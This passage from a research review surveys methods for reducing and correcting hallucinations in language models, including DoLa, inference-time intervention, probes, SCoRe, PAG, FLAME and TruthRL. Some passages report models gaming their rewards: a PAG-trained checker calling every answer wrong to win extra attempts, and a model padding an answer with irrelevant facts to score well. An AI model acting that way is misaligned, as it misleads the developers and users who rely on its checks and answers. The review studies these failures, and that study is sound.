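The combined score rose by 12 to 17 points for every model. But the 33B model gained by answering more questions, and its untruthful answers rose from 37.5% to 43.6%. For example, without DoLa it gave no comment on the effects of red shoes. With DoLa, it answered that they make hiding harder, which the scorer marked as false. On the same test, DoLa corrected the date of the signing of the Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 2 August 1776.

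DoLa had smaller effects on reasoning. It raised scores on school arithmetic by about 1 to 3 points for the three larger models and slightly lowered the score of the smallest.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They first ran true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions through the model. For each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, they trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones. The best classifier was right 83% of the time. They selected the heads with the most accurate classifiers (48 in the main setting) and, for each one, found the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones.

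While the model writes, the method shifts each selected head's activation in that direction:

new activation = old activation + *α* × *σ* × *θ*,

where *θ* is the direction, *σ* is the usual spread of activations along it, and *α* sets the strength of the shift. A larger *α* makes answers more truthful but also produces more replies of "I have no comment".

The share of truthful and informative answers from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Almost all of its answers remained informative, so refusals do not explain the gain. The original LLaMA 7B improved from 30.5% to 43.5%, but adding sample questions and answers to its prompt instead raised its score to 49.5%. Combining the two methods raised it to 51.4%.

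The gains were smaller on other factual tests. With the settings learned from TruthfulQA, LLaMA 7B's score rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. Both tests only required the model to assign the true answer a higher probability than a false one written by GPT-4, which is easier than producing the answer.

TruthfulQA probably suits these methods because the model has often seen the correction in training, which is also why questions about misconceptions suited self-review. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct false information the model learned in training.

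In his 2026 review, Huang similarly objects that a prediction may grow stronger in later layers either because the model is recalling a fact or because it is becoming more confident in a mistake. If the probability of "Urraca" rises from 0.1 in an early layer to 0.6 in the last, DoLa will favour the wrong name for Afonso II's mother, just as it favoured Olympia in the example.

### What each method requires

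The methods differ greatly in cost and in the access they need to the model.

| Method | Feedback signal | Access to the model | Added cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence repair | Token probabilities and search results | Text; probabilities are optional | Several prompts per sentence and a search for each phrase checked | Varshney and colleagues |
| FLARE | Token probabilities and search results | Token probabilities | A search and a rewrite for each uncertain sentence | Jiang and colleagues |
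| Self-RAG | The model's own labels for its text and the passages | Weights, for training | Training, then several candidates per sentence | Asai and colleagues |
| DoLa | Differences between layers | Internal layers | 1% to 8% more writing time | Chuang and colleagues |
| Inference-time intervention | Activations for true and false answers | Activations or weights | Labelled answers, then almost nothing | Li and colleagues |

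Of these methods, sentence repair is the only one that works when users can see only a model's text, as with many commercial systems. DoLa and inference-time intervention need little computation but require access to the model's internal workings, so usually only developers and users of open models can use them.

The main results for all five methods date from 2023, and most come from models that made far more factual errors than current ones do. Later methods develop the same ideas. Huang describes one that combines predictions made from memory, from supplied evidence and from a prompt to abstain, so that a model without reliable information can decline to answer. Others go back and reconsider earlier tokens, which can matter when a model has introduced the wrong person, because changing only the next few words may just produce a fluent sentence about that person.

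### When the model is confidently wrong

The main objection to using low probability as a warning is that models can also give false statements a high probability. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a worst-case scenario. If a model gives a high probability to the claim that Urraca was Afonso's mother, FLARE will accept the sentence without searching.

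Low probability can also give false alarms. A model that consistently gives the same fact may still split the probability between wordings such as "born in" and "a native of", which lowers the probability of each. Varshney and colleagues reduced this problem by considering only the key phrases, but the signal remained weak. On average, the probabilities of true and false phrases differed by only about 0.15.

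They also measured how well low probability identified false sentences, using the area under a precision–recall curve, where a perfect detector scores 1. Their method scored 0.62. Random guessing would have scored about 0.48, because nearly half the sentences were false. The system's 88% detection rate came from checking every key phrase, including those the model had given a high probability.

Snowballing may make the signal even weaker. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to learned word associations that grow stronger after a false premise or a repeated wrong answer, making related false statements more likely. If so, later errors may have high probabilities because they fit the first one, and a system that misses the first error may miss the later ones too.

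More recent detectors look for signs of error in the model's activations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors called probes to flag false names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and label these details in long answers from other models. The probes learned to predict the labels from the activations at each token. They run alongside the model and add almost no computation.

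On Llama 3.3 70B, the simplest probe had an AUC of 0.87, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen false detail higher than a randomly chosen supported one 87% of the time. A version that also made small adjustments to the model scored 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.71. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although they were trained only on factual details.

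*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the simple probe with a small neural network and reports better detection. Both studies suggest that activations contain information about errors that the probabilities of individual words do not.

The labels used to train and test Obeso and colleagues' probes were imperfect. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50. In another test, Claude found 81% of the errors the team added to Wikipedia passages, but it also flagged 16% of the details they left unchanged.

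A probe can flag a false date but cannot supply the right one. Obeso and colleagues demonstrated a system that abstains when the risk of hallucination is high, which prevents a false statement without correcting it. A developer could instead use the probe's warning to start a search, as FLARE does when the model generates low-probability tokens.

Even a good probe may miss a falsehood that the model learned in the same way as a true fact, because the two may produce similar activations. Checking every factual phrase against outside evidence is more likely to catch such errors, but it is slow and takes a lot of computation. It also requires more searches than FLARE, which searches only when the model's confidence is low.

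## The view that revision has to be trained

Most of the methods described so far use models that were not trained to revise. Supporters of training-time correction think this is why prompting so often fails. Kumar and colleagues point out that a strong model can often complete part of a mathematical proof when given the rest, even if it cannot write the whole proof. They think such a model has much of the knowledge it needs but has not learned to use a failed attempt to produce a better one.

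*Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of the failure. Prompting with Self-Refine lowered GPT-3.5's score on school arithmetic from 66.4% to 61.0% over three attempts, and Mistral-7B's from 33.7% to 21.2%. Nearly all the evidence for training, like these examples, concerns reasoning errors in mathematics and code.

### Why copying corrections disappoints

The obvious remedy is supervised fine-tuning on examples of mistakes followed by corrections, which trains the model to write the corrections. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on problems from the MATH dataset. They had the model answer each problem twice, warning it between attempts that there might be an error.

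They built training examples from these answers in two ways. One method, STaR, kept only the cases where the model had corrected a wrong answer. The other paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The last two columns of the table give shares of all problems.

| Training examples | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
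|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections (STaR) | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong and right answers paired | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pairs, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on pairs prevented most of the damage but hardly improved the model's ability to fix mistakes. The model gained 1.8 points between attempts, or nine problems out of 500. STaR alone made the model change even more right answers to wrong ones, presumably because every example showed an answer changing. When the pairs included right answers that were left unchanged, the model stopped correcting anything.

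One of the two causes Kumar and colleagues identify is distribution shift. The fine-tuning examples contain the original model's mistakes, but fine-tuning changes which mistakes the model makes. As it continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

The same thing happened with code. Training on pairs raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing programs written by another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when it revised its own programs on HumanEval, a coding test, its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

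The other cause is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to write a good first answer and then repeat it with few or no changes. This also happened under ordinary reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The first and second answers both improved, but the gap between them did not grow. An ordinary reward does not favour correction, because a model can earn full reward on the training problems either by correcting its mistakes or by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

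### How SCoRe trains the second attempt

Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) to avoid both problems. The model learns from answers it has just written, which deals with distribution shift. Two stages of training discourage it from repeating its first answer.

In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. Leaving out a small general penalty, training maximises the average value of

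*r*(*y*₂) − *β*₂ × KL₁,

where *r*(*y*₂) is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. KL₁ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its first answer have moved from the original ones, and *β*₂ sets the strength of the penalty. Since the first answer can hardly change, the model can earn more only by improving the second.

In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and training maximises the average value of

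*r*(*y*₁) + *r*(*y*₂) + *α*[*r*(*y*₂) − *r*(*y*₁)] − *β*₁(KL₁ + KL₂).

A weaker penalty, *β*₁, now applies to both answers. The term with *α* is a bonus for progress between attempts. Kumar and colleagues set *α* to 10, which gives the second answer these rewards before any penalty:

| First answer | Second answer | Basic reward | Bonus | Total for the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +10 | 11 |
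| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −10 | −10 |

A right second answer now earns 11 points more than a wrong one, instead of one point more, whether the first answer was right or wrong. Training credits each answer only with its own reward, so a deliberate mistake in the first answer earns nothing, even though fixing it earns the second answer 11 points.

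### What SCoRe improved

After this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 60.0% of the MATH problems on its first attempt and 64.4% after revision. Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point gain in self-correction, which is the difference between the trained model's 4.4-point gain from revising and the original model's 11.2-point loss. The trained model's final accuracy was 11.8 points higher than the original model's first-attempt accuracy of 52.6%, and 7.4 of those points came from better first attempts.

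Spoiling fewer right answers accounted for 14.4 of the 15.6 points, and fixing more wrong ones accounted for only 1.2. The share of right answers that revision spoiled fell from 30.0% to 2.3%, while the share of wrong answers it fixed rose from 9.7% to 14.5%.

The figure also depends on the prompt. Kumar and colleagues used a prompt suggesting that the answer might contain an error, and Liu and colleagues had found that such wording can itself lower accuracy. With Self-Refine's prompts, the original model's accuracy fell only from 52.8% to 51.8%.

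SCoRe has a smaller advantage over reinforcement learning that trains the model to give a single good answer. That method raised first-answer accuracy to 61.8%, which is higher than SCoRe's first-answer accuracy and 2.6 points below its final accuracy. On this test, learning to revise therefore let the model solve about 13 more problems out of 500, but it had to write a second answer each time. Both features of SCoRe seem to have contributed, since final accuracy was 61.4% without the first stage and 62.6% without the bonus.

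SCoRe's revisions improved accuracy more than independent sampling did when both used the same number of solutions per problem, the comparison the sceptics had asked for. With 32 solutions, voting among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5.

Training also increased the benefit of revision for code. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on HumanEval. Before training, its score rose from 53.7% to 56.7% between attempts, and after training it rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. Its first answers had not improved, so the whole gain came from revision.

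### Separate correctors, repeated attempts and built-in checks

An earlier method uses a second model to correct the first one's outputs. In *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) collected many outputs for each request and paired worse ones with better ones. They chose a pair more often if the improvement was large and the two texts were similar, so the corrector learned to make small, useful changes. In one example, the question asked how many hours someone spends grooming her dogs. The original program gave the answer in minutes, and the corrector added a division by 60.

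On school arithmetic, the corrector raised the accuracy of a small model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, from 8.6% to 21.3%. When the corrector received only the wrong programs, accuracy reached 24.2%. The difference implies that it normally spoiled about a third of the right programs, which did little harm because so few were right. The other tasks were to include required words and to avoid toxic language, so none tested facts. Kumar and colleagues also object that the method requires running two models.

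Qu and colleagues instead train one model to make several attempts at a problem. In their method, RISE, each training example contains the model's own attempt followed by a better answer, which is either written by a stronger model or the best of 16 samples from the model itself. Training gives more weight to answers that score well. The process then repeats with new attempts from the updated model, which limits distribution shift.

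With a stronger model's help, Llama 2 7B scored 37.3% on school arithmetic with one answer, 51.0% with a vote among five independent answers, and 55.0% with a vote among five successive attempts. Without that help, successive attempts did worse than independent ones. Llama 3 8B scored 73.8% with successive attempts and 80.7% with independent ones. Qu and colleagues had run only one round of the version without help and expected it to need more.

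*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to judge each solution before deciding whether to stop or try again. The training examples contain up to three of the model's own wrong solutions, each followed by a check that rejects it, and then a correct solution and a check that accepts it. The fine-tuning loss excludes the wrong solutions, so the model does not learn to write them. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers.

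Fine-tuning on about 3,100 examples raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH from 51.0% to 81.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. The gain from fine-tuning probably owes little to correction, because training on the same number of long solutions from a larger reasoning model gave 80.2%, and the developers' own instruction-tuned version scored 83.2%. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, improved only from 48.0% to 55.0%. Ma and colleagues do report that reinforcement learning raised Qwen's fix rate and lowered its break rate.

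### Training the check and the revision together

A model trained with SCoRe writes a second answer even when the first is right. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to check its answer and revise only if it finds an error. The model earns a reward for each right answer and each correct verdict on its own answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH.

| Training | First answer | Final answer |
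|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 52.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, two answers | 62.1% | 64.0% |
| SCoRe, rebuilt by Jiang and colleagues | 61.9% | 63.9% |
| PAG | 62.2% | 65.2% |

In this test, SCoRe did no better than ordinary training with two answers. Jiang and colleagues had to rebuild SCoRe because the original code was not public, so their version may have differed from the original in ways that affected the result.

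PAG improved the model's checking much more than its final answers. The trained model recognised 65.8% of its wrong answers, up from 4.4%, and 91.2% of its right ones, up from 52.9%. At those rates, it would reject a wrong answer on about 25% of all problems and a right answer on about 5%. Yet revision raised accuracy by only three points. Even if the model spoiled every right answer it rejected, it fixed at most about a third of the errors it found.

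Training both skills at once can also produce a useless checker. When Jiang and colleagues counted the reward for a later revision toward the check as well, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because that always gave it another attempt. They prevented this by rewarding each step separately.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) alternates between rewarding a model's answers and rewarding its verdicts on them. A model finds flaws more reliably when it can see a reference solution, so *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trains the model to give the same feedback without seeing that solution. Simply imitating that feedback led to distribution shift again, because the model's own feedback soon departed from the examples.

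*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) jointly trains a model to revise and to answer from scratch. As a side effect, the model often revises itself so much that its responses become extremely long.

### Corrections that improve the first answer

Several experiments suggest that training on corrections mainly teaches a model to answer better at the first attempt. *First Try Matters* (2025) compares two kinds of worked solution to the same 6,000 mathematics problems. In one, the model that wrote the solution corrects a wrong answer along the way, and in the other it only confirms a right one. Models trained on the corrections did no better than those trained on the confirmations. Adding more such reflection to the training data mostly raised the accuracy of the first answer.

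*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a pilot in which two Qwen3 models learned to predict the text of corrections but did not reliably make corrections when solving problems. The evidence is weak because the pilot tested each model on only 20 or 25 questions, and the models could already answer most of them.

He, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correction is More than Refinement*, argue that the goal should be better first answers, because a model that only revises will make the same mistake the next time it sees the question. They study models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. When a revision changes an answer from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, they train the model to prefer the right answer from the start.

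### Whether the skill carries over to facts

All these methods need some way to score answers during training. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and in code it can run tests. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that PAG cannot be used where no such checker exists. Short factual questions can also have an answer key, and *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) takes its reward for factual answers from a collection of texts. But a biography of several paragraphs has no single right answer to compare it with.

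A model might instead learn to revise in mathematics and then apply the skill to facts. None of these studies tests this directly by training a model to correct mathematics and then reporting its fix and break rates on factual questions. Ma and colleagues come closest, with a Qwen model whose scores rose after training on mathematics, from 61.1% to 90.8% on StrategyQA, which combines everyday knowledge with reasoning, and from 46.0% to 50.0% on a set of science and engineering questions. These are final scores, so they do not show whether the model corrected any false statements. The instruction-trained version of the same model scored 81.2% on StrategyQA, which suggests that much of the gain on that test had causes other than learning to revise.

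The skill may not carry over. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning did not teach models to correct mathematics in Korean when they could not already reason well in Korean. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers that a model sometimes produces, so it can do little if the model never produces any. Similarly, a model that never learned a person's birthday would produce few correct answers to reward.

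Qu and colleagues predict that RISE would fail on knowledge questions for this reason. They expect such training would only encourage hallucination, by teaching the model to pick up misleading patterns from its earlier attempts, but they did not test this.

SCoRe's reward could also encourage guessing on factual questions. If the first answer is wrong, replying "I don't know" scores 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.55 on average. A model trained this way and asked for Adam Kalai's birthday would learn to replace its first guess with another instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

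Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025), in *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, did train models to correct factual answers. They had two small models answer 500 simple factual questions from the Natural Questions set and then correct their answers, and they fine-tuned each model on its successful corrections. After several rounds, they tested the models on another 500 questions.

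Phi3-mini's first answers were right 29.4% of the time before training. In the best setting, its first answers reached 39.2% and its corrected answers 39.4%, so revision added almost nothing. When the first answers always came from the untrained model, corrections raised accuracy from 29.4% to 37.4%. Corrections by the other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, never scored higher than its first answers.

These figures are probably too high, because they come from a single run and give the best score from any round. The scorer also counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer, so naming two candidates could raise the score. Training on 500 questions is unlikely to have taught Phi3-mini the facts needed for the other 500. It more likely helped the model use facts it had already learned, or state them in a form the scorer accepted.

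Some of the gain from a second attempt may not need training. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Qwen 2.5 7B, which apparently had no training in correction, improved from 58.5% to 63.2% on TriviaQA when it tried again. The larger Gemma 3 27B gained 3.7 points. When Qwen changed a wrong answer, the new one was right 27.4% of the time, so most of these changes replaced one false answer with another.

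A separate corrector can also learn from factual errors. *CECOR* (2026) trains one to recover true claims from deliberately corrupted versions, then trains it further on false claims from fact-checking datasets. Those claims may differ from the false claims a language model makes, so the corrector could face the same mismatch as the Gemini model that learned to repair PaLM 2's programs but not its own.

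## The view that models should be trained to state fewer falsehoods

A model trained to revise still has to find the mistakes in its first answer. Other researchers use factual feedback to train the model to make fewer mistakes in that first answer. This is also training-time correction, but the trained model does not need to revise its answers and usually does not need a search engine. Nearly all experiments with this approach concern false or unsupported statements about the world, whereas most work on trained revision concerns reasoning errors.

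### Learning from pairs of answers

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write several answers to the same request, scored each answer for accuracy, and trained the model to favour the more accurate answer in each pair. For example, ten biographies of one person give up to 45 pairs, and no human has to label them.

The first of two scoring methods was FActScore, the share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports. The second used no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a language model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group, so 15 answers of "cello" would give 0.75. This measures how consistently the model answers, so a falsehood it has learned firmly would also score well.

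The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, it minimises

loss = −log σ(*β*[log(*p*(*w*)/*p*₀(*w*)) − log(*p*(*l*)/*p*₀(*l*))]),

where *p* is an answer's probability under the model in training, *p*₀ is its probability under the original model, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss falls as *w* becomes more likely and *l* less likely, relative to where each started.

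In the first version of the paper, the trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an error rate 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. The published version (2024) changed these figures to 53% and 50%. Training on FActScore pairs was the only method tested that gave more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones on both tasks. The other methods included DoLa and inference-time intervention, which change the model's word choices or activations as it writes.

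Ranking whole answers is crude because the preferred answer may still contain false sentences. *Mask-DPO* (2025) therefore trains only on the true sentences in the preferred answer and the false sentences in the rejected one.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on more accurate text from elsewhere works better still. They gave Llama 2 7B retrieved documents to help it write biographies, which raised its FActScore from 39.1% to 55.4%, and then trained the same model on those biographies to write without documents.

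| Training | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Imitate its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitate the document-assisted biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Prefer its own better biographies to its own worse ones | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Prefer the document-assisted biographies to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

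Training on the more accurate examples made the model less accurate, and Lin and colleagues think this is because the examples contained facts the model did not know. A model that learns to prefer biographies full of unfamiliar details may learn to include such details in every biography, even when it knows little about the person.

The full method, FLAME, therefore trains on the model's own answers when a request calls for facts and on human answers when it does not, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. It also trains on preference pairs ranked by factual accuracy. With Llama 2 70B, FLAME raised FActScore on biographies by 5.6 points over standard training. On general requests, a judging model chose FLAME's replies over those from standard training 51.2% of the time, so the model had not become less helpful.

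### Why rewarding precision alone goes wrong

The preference pairs in these studies come from answers collected before training. Online reinforcement learning, which SCoRe also uses, instead rewards new answers throughout training, so it requires a fast scorer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a Meta paper first released in August 2025, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore's claim extraction, searches and checks in parallel, which cut the time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds.

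Choosing what to reward is a problem regardless of speed. If the reward is factual precision, a response with one safe fact scores as high as one with fifty correct facts, and it is much easier to write. Adding credit for the number of true facts encourages the model to include irrelevant ones. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

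Chen and colleagues combined three terms to prevent this:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × *B*.

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the number of all claims, so the first term is close to precision. The second term rewards detail, but because of the logarithm, each extra fact adds less than the one before. *B* is 1 if a judging model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

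Suppose a short answer makes 5 claims, all supported, and a long one makes 40 claims, 32 of them supported. A third answer contains 40 supported claims, but most are off the subject. Suppose also that only the long, relevant answer earns the bonus. With natural logarithms, the rewards are:

| Weights | Short answer | Long, relevant answer | Long, off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *λ* = 0, *μ* = 0 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
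| *λ* = 0, *μ* = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| *λ* = 0.01, *μ* = 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| *λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.23 | 1.35 |

With the bonus, the long, relevant answer scores higher than the short one. But the bonus is worth only about ten points of precision, which is too little to offset the off-topic answer's perfect accuracy. The formula therefore reduces the incentive to go off topic but doesn't remove it.

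### What Meta's reward achieved

Chen and colleagues first used Llama 3.1 8B's own most accurate responses to teach it to reason before answering, then applied reinforcement learning with about 4,000 synthetic questions. The table gives averages over six sets of requests for long factual answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

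| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
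| All three (*λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In the main reported result, the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported claims rose by 23%. The model in this version was rewarded for precision and relevance but not for detail. The average answer had about 11 fewer unsupported claims and between five and six more supported ones, so the model did not improve only by saying less.

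The model trained on precision alone also did not write shorter answers in this comparison. It gave more supported claims than the original, but GPT-4o judged its answers worse, which Chen and colleagues attribute to irrelevant facts. The first term of the reward may have helped prevent very short answers, because the extra 1 in the denominator gives an answer with a single true claim a score of only 0.5.

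The gain in detail depended on the questions. The number of supported claims rose only from 36.8 to 37.2 on LongFact, but from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory, a set of questions chosen for difficulty. Training the same model with DPO gave almost the same average precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers only 37.8% of the time. Compared with DPO, online training therefore improved the quality of the answers more than their precision.

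Chen and colleagues also found that the model often used synthesis, summary, definition and comparison in the reasoning it wrote before its answers. Reasoning about mathematics and code relies more on checking and backtracking. The gain in accuracy therefore may not come mainly from the model catching its own mistakes.

A different reward led to shorter answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a long answer 1 point if every claim in it was supported and 0 otherwise, and deducted up to 0.2 for lack of detail. Under this rule, a model can lose the full point by including one doubtful claim, but can gain at most 0.2 by adding detail.

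Qwen3-4B's precision on LongFact rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, but its answers shrank from 22.6 claims to 14.7. That works out to about six fewer supported claims and two fewer unsupported ones per answer. On biographies, where the model had been much less accurate, unsupported claims fell from about 11.8 to 1.9 per answer and supported ones rose from about 4.8 to 6.1, even though it refused roughly 30% of the requests. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the number of claims directly, the answers became longer but less accurate.

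*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) blames the scorers, which check what a model says but not whether it leaves out information a full answer should contain. It proposes listing the information each answer should cover and rewarding the model for covering it.

### Rewarding what the model already knows

A list of facts to cover could repeat FLAME's problem if it includes facts the model never learned. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by drawing the list from the model itself. In their method, KLCF, they ask the original model each question eight times, split the answers into claims and check the claims against Wikipedia. They remove duplicates and trivial items from the supported claims and use the rest as a checklist for that question. They also use both the supported and refuted claims to train a small model to estimate whether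 a claim is true.

During reinforcement learning, each answer receives three scores. Recall is the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly. Checklist precision is the share stated correctly out of the items that the answer either states correctly or contradicts. The truth score is the small model's average rating of all the claims in the answer. In the main setting, recall and checklist precision each have a weight of one quarter, and the truth score has a weight of one half. Smaller terms cover general quality, format and length.

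Suppose the checklist has ten facts. A cautious answer states two correctly, contradicts none and has a truth score of 0.9. A fuller one states seven correctly, contradicts one, omits two and has a truth score of 0.8. The cautious answer ranks higher on the truth score alone, but the fuller one has the higher weighted total, 0.79 against 0.75.

The experiments show the same tension. These results are for Qwen2.5-14B on LongWiki, a test that requires long answers about subjects in Wikipedia.

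| Reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Truth score only | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| Both (main setting) | 55.2% | 68.1% |

Training with both rewards raised precision by nearly 12 points and recall slightly. Training with the truth score alone gave much higher precision but cut recall by almost half. Li and colleagues also tried Chain-of-Verification prompting on the untrained model, which lowered precision to 38.1% and recall to 43.5% on LongWiki. That model had not been trained to follow instructions, which probably put a method with several prompts at a disadvantage.

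KLCF does its searching before training begins. Preparing the checklists and the small model takes about 20 hours, but scoring an answer then takes about 2 seconds, compared with more than 10 for parallel versions of FActScore and VeriScore.

### Teaching a model when to decline

A model can leave a doubtful fact out of a long answer, but on a short question about one fact it can only answer or abstain. Rewarding only right answers makes guessing the better choice, and so would SCoRe's bonus for improving on a first answer.

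*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an average reward of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so guessing scores higher than abstaining on average only when *p* is above one half.

The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer. Under a two-level reward, both score −1, so training favours neither. Under the three-level reward, the abstention scores 0 and the wrong answer −1, which puts the abstention half a point above the average. If the group also contains two right answers, the average rises to 0.25 and the abstention falls below it. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it keeps getting wrong and to answer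 those it can often get right.

The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's average results on four sets of factual questions. The model trained on only one of them, CRAG.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents: none | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No documents: two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No documents: three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With retrieved documents: none | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
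| With retrieved documents: two-level reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With retrieved documents: three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-level reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. Without documents, the three-level reward cut wrong answers by more than half, but only because the model abstained more often, and right answers fell slightly. With documents, the model also gave more right answers than before.

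Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which changes how sure a model should be before it answers. These results are for CRAG with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays when *p* exceeds | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They prefer a reward of 0 because it gives the largest gap between right and wrong answers, but that measure gives abstentions no value. Someone who valued each abstention at half a right answer would choose the last row, so the best reward depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

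VeriFY, a self-checking routine that Altinisik and colleagues modelled on Chain-of-Verification, trains a model to abstain if its answers before and after a checking question are inconsistent. The training examples must include wrong first answers, because otherwise they would contain no failed checks.

Ordinary fine-tuning makes every word in an example more likely. An example that begins by naming Urraca as Afonso II's mother and ends by abstaining would teach the model both to abstain and to say "Urraca". Altinisik and colleagues therefore leave the false answers out of the loss, which is called masking. The model still reads the false answers, so it can learn how to respond to them without learning to write them.

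In all eight models tested on TriviaQA, masking only the false answers led to more right answers than training without masking. But five of the eight also gave more wrong answers, mainly because they abstained less. For Gemma-2-2B, masking raised right answers from 49.3% to 54.4% and wrong ones from 13.2% to 17.5%. These results support masking as a way to avoid needless abstention, but they provide little evidence that unmasked training teaches a model many falsehoods.

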